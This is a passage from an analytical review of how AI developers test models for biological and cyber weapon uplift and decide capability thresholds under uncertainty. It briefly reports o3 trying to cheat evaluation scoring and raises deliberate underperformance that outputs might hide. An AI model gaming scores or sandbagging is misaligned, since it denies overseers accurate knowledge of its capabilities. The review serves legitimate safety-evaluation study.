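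The largest reported gain comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, including VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47, who had a technical background and some programming experience, mostly did one computer task each, either with models or without them.

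Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), because the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, so the assisted novices scored above the virologists' average of 22%.

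The one exception was a long virology design task, on which the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

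### Why the results differ

| Trial | Task | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 6.6% of people | 5.2% of people |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Write an attack plan in two days | 25% of marks | 63% of marks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer questions and do computer tasks | about 5% correct | just over 17% correct |

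All three trials used models from around the middle of 2025, so these differences can't be due to the models' age. The earlier trials with GPT-4 and its contemporaries may well have found so little because those models were older.

The nature of the task probably matters most. A person can answer a written question by passing on a model's answer, and the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues would often have scored higher had they done only that. They got 27.7% on VCT, whereas o3, one of the models available to them, had scored 43.8% on its own. The trial therefore shows that novices can get much of a model's knowledge out of it, but it adds little evidence about work that a model can't do for them, such as growing cells in a dish.

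How researchers count success also has a large effect on the measured uplift. Anthropic gave marks for partly correct plans, while the main result of the laboratory trial counted only people who finished all three core tasks. Every plan in Anthropic's trial contained at least one critical failure, so if Anthropic had counted only plans without such failures, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. Ratios can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain than Anthropic did as a ratio, but a much smaller one in percentage points (about 12 against 38), because their novices started from a lower score.

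Participants' lack of skill with the models may have limited their results in the laboratory. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that people learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

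### Whether question scores predict real help

Critics had doubted the biology tests before any of these results came out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for precise threat models and realistic, properly controlled assessments. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biology testing of eight developers. They concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous. They thought VCT was the most informative of the common tests. They criticized ProtocolQA because its errors are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure.

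Ho and Berg also considered two obstacles that written tests miss, the need for practised physical skill and the need for an equipped laboratory. They thought sceptics somewhat overstated the difficulty of acquiring the skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above other difficulties. Many people already have access to a laboratory. Because the tests had left the danger plausible, Ho and Berg agreed with Anthropic's decision to tighten its safeguards.

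The critics' best example comes from the laboratory trial. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 matched or beat human experts on LAB-Bench's questions about DNA cloning. But when novices in the trial asked models for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

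The trial also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was thought to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge. Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Lack of hands-on skill may protect against misuse less than many people assume, at least for the simpler steps.

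According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, trials like this one understate the risk because current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. But this is evidence about the quality of the instructions, and the novices in the trial struggled partly because they could not tell good instructions from bad ones. A better model would help by making fewer mistakes, though only another trial could measure how much.

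### Speed, cost and statistical power

The strongest argument for question scores is that developers can have them in time for release decisions. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote that companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory, and the model group had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2. Scores on VCT have since risen from 43.8% for o3 to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the trial's results can't be used to work out how much extra help those 10 points represent.

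The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the question set VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another question set. Rerunning a question set on a new model costs very little, but Righetti argues that this advantage shrinks when models pass the expert scores within months and someone has to pay for a new test. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model alongside the first would add relatively little. He considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger problem than money.

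Automatic tests are also far more precise, because a tester can run a model on hundreds of questions many times. A trial produces one result per person, and few people succeed. The forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues expected that in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence, rising to 11% in 2030. If they are right, a repeat of the same size would probably find no statistically significant difference between the groups in either year, even if the models had become somewhat more helpful. A more informative trial would need more participants, more time or easier tasks.

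Ho and Berg note that a trial that supplies a working laboratory may overstate how much a model could help someone starting from nothing, while eight weeks may be too short to show what a determined attacker could do. Developers also worry about groups other than novices. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is difficult to define success at designing something new.

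He proposes running a large trial about every six months and using its results to interpret the quick tests that developers run on each model between trials. If a trial showed a dangerous gain, the developer would tighten the safeguards on models it had already released. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't add safeguards to the copies afterwards, so it would need the trial results before release.

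## How threshold decisions were made when tests could not rule a danger out

Uplift trials take too long to settle a release decision, and by 2025 few of the quick biology tests could still show that a new model lacked dangerous knowledge. But developers had to decide whether each model had reached a capability threshold. Some began to apply stronger safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous.

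### What a low score can establish

The argument for releasing a model because it scored low on a test has two premises:

1. A model that could give dangerous help would pass this test.
2. The testers brought out the model's full ability.

If both are true and the model fails, it can't give dangerous help. If the model passes, we learn very little, because many harmless models would pass too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats multiple-choice questions this way. It takes low scores as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help an attacker, but calls the knowledge in the questions "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

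Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy test 98% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is dangerous as:

(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 2%

The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

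| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 30% |
| Fails the easy test | 2% |
| Fails, but poor elicitation would make a dangerous model fail 20% of the time | 18% |
| Passes | 41% |
| Passes, when 95% of harmless models also pass | 31% |

The last row describes a saturated test. A pass leaves the developer almost exactly where it started, and models hardly ever fail.

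The first premise is fairly safe to assume for a test of basic facts but less so for a hard test. A model could miss most of the questions in SecureBio's World-Class Biology and still be very useful to a beginner. Replacing an easy test with a harder one gives a developer room to measure more capable models and makes a high score more alarming, but it also makes a low score less reassuring.

The second premise fails more often than a reader of system cards might expect. ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it in July 2025. According to OpenAI, the agent began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and it scored below the older o3 on samples of the pathogen and molecular biology questions. Anthropic had a similar problem with a set of AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440, perhaps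 partly because Anthropic had tuned its prompts for the older model. Both scores were well below the cutoff of 0.6, so the conclusion did not change, but with a cutoff of 0.4 only the older model would have been flagged.

A model might also hold back deliberately. When METR tested o3, it found that the model tried to cheat the scoring in about 1% of attempts. According to OpenAI, METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance but warned that the model's outputs might not reveal it. OpenAI describes its own test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound can prove that a model has a capability, but a developer arguing that a model lacks one needs an upper bound, which it can get only by adding a safety margin to the measured score.

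Once a model has passed the easy tests, the developer can run a harder test, rely on expert judgement, or assume that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic used a harder test for autonomous software work. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) at a data-cleaning task with a cutoff of 20% success, and Anthropic declared the task "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". Anthropic still had a set of 42 longer programming problems, of which Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6, below the cutoff of half. In biology, developers had fewer unsaturated tests left.

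### OpenAI's models "on the cusp"

In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biological risk but wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would meet the threshold for High, and OpenAI expected models to reach it in the near future. One result was a score of 62% on an easier, single-answer version of SecureBio's virology questions, on which human experts averaged 40%. OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests. It also encouraged others to prepare, for example by strengthening the physical security of materials that could contribute to a biological threat.

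Two months later, OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" statement for o3 and o4-mini and placed both models below High. In the biology results it cited, both models outscored the typical expert on the virology and tacit-knowledge questions, but all except one version fell short of the median scientist on open-ended ProtocolQA. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made the decision, but the card does not explain how the group weighed them.

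In the card's summary, OpenAI argued that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that this risk was limited because experts already know so much. This argument applies only to experts, while the High level is about novices, and the card gave no specific reason to think that o3 would fail to help them. Because o3 was rated below High, OpenAI's policy did not require a Safeguards Report.

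In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the agent scored close to o3 and did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that several recent improvements could together move a model over the threshold, even if each one looked minor.

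Experts who tested ChatGPT agent had found some new strengths. SecureBio chose ten World-Class Biology questions that require searching the literature and o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found that it cited obscure publications more accurately and handled longer requests with several parts. But it still failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

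OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and others with laboratory experience, and thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent also got details wrong that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

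OpenAI seems mainly to have become less willing to accept doubt. The evidence does not establish that ChatGPT agent had crossed a threshold that o3 had not. OpenAI had also had five months since its February warning to prepare safeguards. That probably made a High rating easier to adopt, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

### Anthropic and the burden of proof

Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, under the company's policy, a model needs the stricter safeguards if it has reached a threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one.

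Under Anthropic's rule, o3 would probably have needed stronger safeguards in April 2025, because it was on the cusp of a threshold and so not far below it. OpenAI instead asked whether o3 had reached High and decided it had not. The two companies could therefore have agreed completely about what a model could do and still made opposite decisions.

Anthropic had also largely decided to use stricter safeguards before it had Opus 4's final results. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply them to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

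The test results then gave Anthropic little reason to change its mind. In the trial of written attack plans, Opus 4's gain of 2.53 times was close to the cutoff of 2.8. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes the system card as saying that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and it did only about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short computational biology tasks. Anthropic concluded, in a passage that Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

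Test results had more influence on the decision about Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4. Its gains over Claude 3.7 Sonnet were modest, and Anthropic released it without the stricter safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each of its critical capability levels, to flag models that may reach that level before the next risk assessment. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

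Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, did not set off the same alert. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) says that it did, but Google DeepMind's report contradicts this. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench's DNA cloning questions, and the two models' scores on VCT did not differ significantly. Between the two releases, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to give more weight to the harm it expected a model to add in the real world and less to the model's capability in isolation.

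The new approach relied heavily on expert judgement. Specialists worked through detailed attack scenarios with Gemini 3 Pro and compared its help with what they could find online. They found that it mostly saved time and usually left out details that an attacker would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the one that Hong and colleagues later published. This evidence supports a verdict better than a quiz score does. But because both the model and the assessment method changed, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two verdicts was due to the model.

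Gemini 3 Pro did set off the alert for cybersecurity. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older set, so that set could no longer be used to argue that the model lacked the dangerous capability. In a newer set of 13 challenges, it solved none from start to finish, and Google DeepMind judged that it was below the critical level. The newer result is reassuring but imprecise, because a model that could solve 20% of such challenges would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 13.

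In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", a stage between ordinary testing and a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary of the change, says these levels trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. Intermediate levels suit evidence that accumulates gradually, since a company can respond to moderate doubt with moderate measures.

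### Ratings for hacking ability

Test scores had a clearer role in cybersecurity, at least while models were failing the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below High because it had not succeeded "sufficiently" on professional hacking challenges and had not completed either simulated network attack without being given part of the code. The second reason is much stronger, because o3 had solved 59% of the professional challenges and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been sufficient.

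By December 2025, OpenAI had a more explicit rule that a model had to excel at all three of its main hacking tests to be rated High, but that excelling at them was not enough on its own. If a model did well on all three, OpenAI still had to choose between relying on expert judgement and acting out of precaution.

In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity. The model's strong results on the cyber range and CVE-Bench removed much of the case for a lower rating, but they did not show that it could attack a well-defended organisation.

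Testers had more direct evidence for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI named Critical in September 2026. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which is part of the dangerous capability itself rather than a proxy for it. The evidence still fell short of OpenAI's original definition of Critical, which referred to well-defended targets and flaws of every severity, so someone had to judge whether it was enough.

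Biology tests offer no such direct evidence, so precautionary ratings are likely to remain more common in biology than in hacking.

Anthropic handled cybersecurity differently. Its policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability when it released Opus 4, and the company said the subject required ongoing assessment instead. Anthropic ran dozens of challenges and judged that the model was not catastrophically dangerous, but no score on those challenges would have automatically required stronger safeguards.

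### Which scores would have caused concern

Critics have objected that OpenAI never explained why o3's virology results did not imply meaningful help for novices. On the harder form of VCT, o3 outscored 94% of virologists answering questions in their own fields. OpenAI's card for o3 reported only the easier single-answer form.

One possible answer is that knowing virology is not enough, because a novice still has to do the laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues gave that answer some support, since novices with models from that period were no more likely than those without them to complete the core tasks, but the results came out ten months after o3. The argument would also have applied to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High, so it can't by itself explain why the two models got different ratings.

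A broader complaint is that developers do not say which scores would worry them. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' commitments are so vague that it is hard to predict their decisions or to check afterwards whether they kept their word. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a policy that leaves the decision to the company's own judgement.

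The developers' published documents address part of this complaint. Anthropic stated numerical cutoffs for many of its tests of Opus 4. OpenAI has since published indicative cutoffs for several biology tests, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Google DeepMind describes its biological assessment as a holistic decision led by experts, which implies that no single score determines the result. A holistic decision is reasonable when every test is an imperfect proxy, but a company can still say in advance what combination of evidence would change its mind.

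A company could also defend withholding a cutoff on security grounds. Anthropic withholds the details of the attacks it worries about most, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. This is a good reason to keep scenarios private but a weaker reason to withhold a cutoff, because an attacker learns very little from knowing that a company would worry about a score of 40% on a private test.

Some vagueness may be unavoidable, because nobody knows what score on a virology test corresponds to a given increase in the chance of an attack. A precise cutoff could suggest more knowledge than the developer has, but it would let outsiders see when a company had changed its standard. The main difficulty in comparing OpenAI's decisions of April and July 2025 was telling whether the standard had changed.

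### The case for precaution and its cost

The usual defence of precaution is that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some users, while missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards are worth applying when:

p × harm prevented if the model is dangerous > cost of the safeguards

Suppose the safeguards would prevent harm worth 20 times their cost if the model were dangerous. They would then be worthwhile whenever p exceeded 5%. In the earlier table, only the model that failed a well-run easy test falls below that level. Under the same rule, weaker evidence is enough to justify cheaper safeguards.

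Anthropic tried to limit the drawbacks of its precautions. For Opus 4, it used classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected these to block some legitimate requests and to need a moderate amount of extra computing power. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. Precaution would be harder to defend if it meant refusing every question about viruses, because much of the harm would fall on vaccine researchers.

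A precautionary rating also lets a developer release a model with safeguards while it continues to investigate. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so a developer that insists on proof before adding safeguards will wait longest for the models that are hardest to clear. Anthropic said it might remove the stricter safeguards from Opus 4 if it later found that the model did not need them.

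Precautionary ratings have tended to persist. Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI continued to treat its models, including GPT-5.5, as High for biological risk, and that Anthropic applied safeguards equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8. By August 2026, OpenAI's newest models had passed most of its cutoffs for helping novices. Those results confirmed a rating OpenAI had adopted a year earlier and required no new decision. Only very low scores could have led OpenAI to reconsider the rating, and a stronger model was never likely to produce them.

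The main worry about precaution is that once a company assumes its models are dangerous, tests for that level of danger no longer affect what it does, and it has less reason to pay for better ones. It may never learn whether the assumption was right.

Developers have partly avoided this problem by testing for the next threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the successor to Opus 4, lists biology tests meant to rule out the need for the next set of safeguards, ASL-4. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 was below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. That September, it likewise treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

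Ruling out danger is even harder at the next level, CB-2, because a test has to measure whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, and few such people exist to write the questions or provide a baseline. Comparing each model with the last one is easier, but small gains can add up, as OpenAI noted when it rated ChatGPT agent High. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in biology and acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7.

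Anthropic also moved away from fixed thresholds in the policy it adopted in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy puts less weight on whether tests rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This fits the evidence better, since few tests could still rule anything out, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria for checking a decision.

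When a developer already treats a model as dangerous, the argument for releasing it depends on whether the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues call this a control argument, as opposed to an inability argument. Capability tests still matter because they indicate how strong the safeguards need to be. A model that raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth and a model that raises it tenfold could have the same rating. If one determined user in a hundred gets past the safeguards, the consequences would be much worse with the second model.
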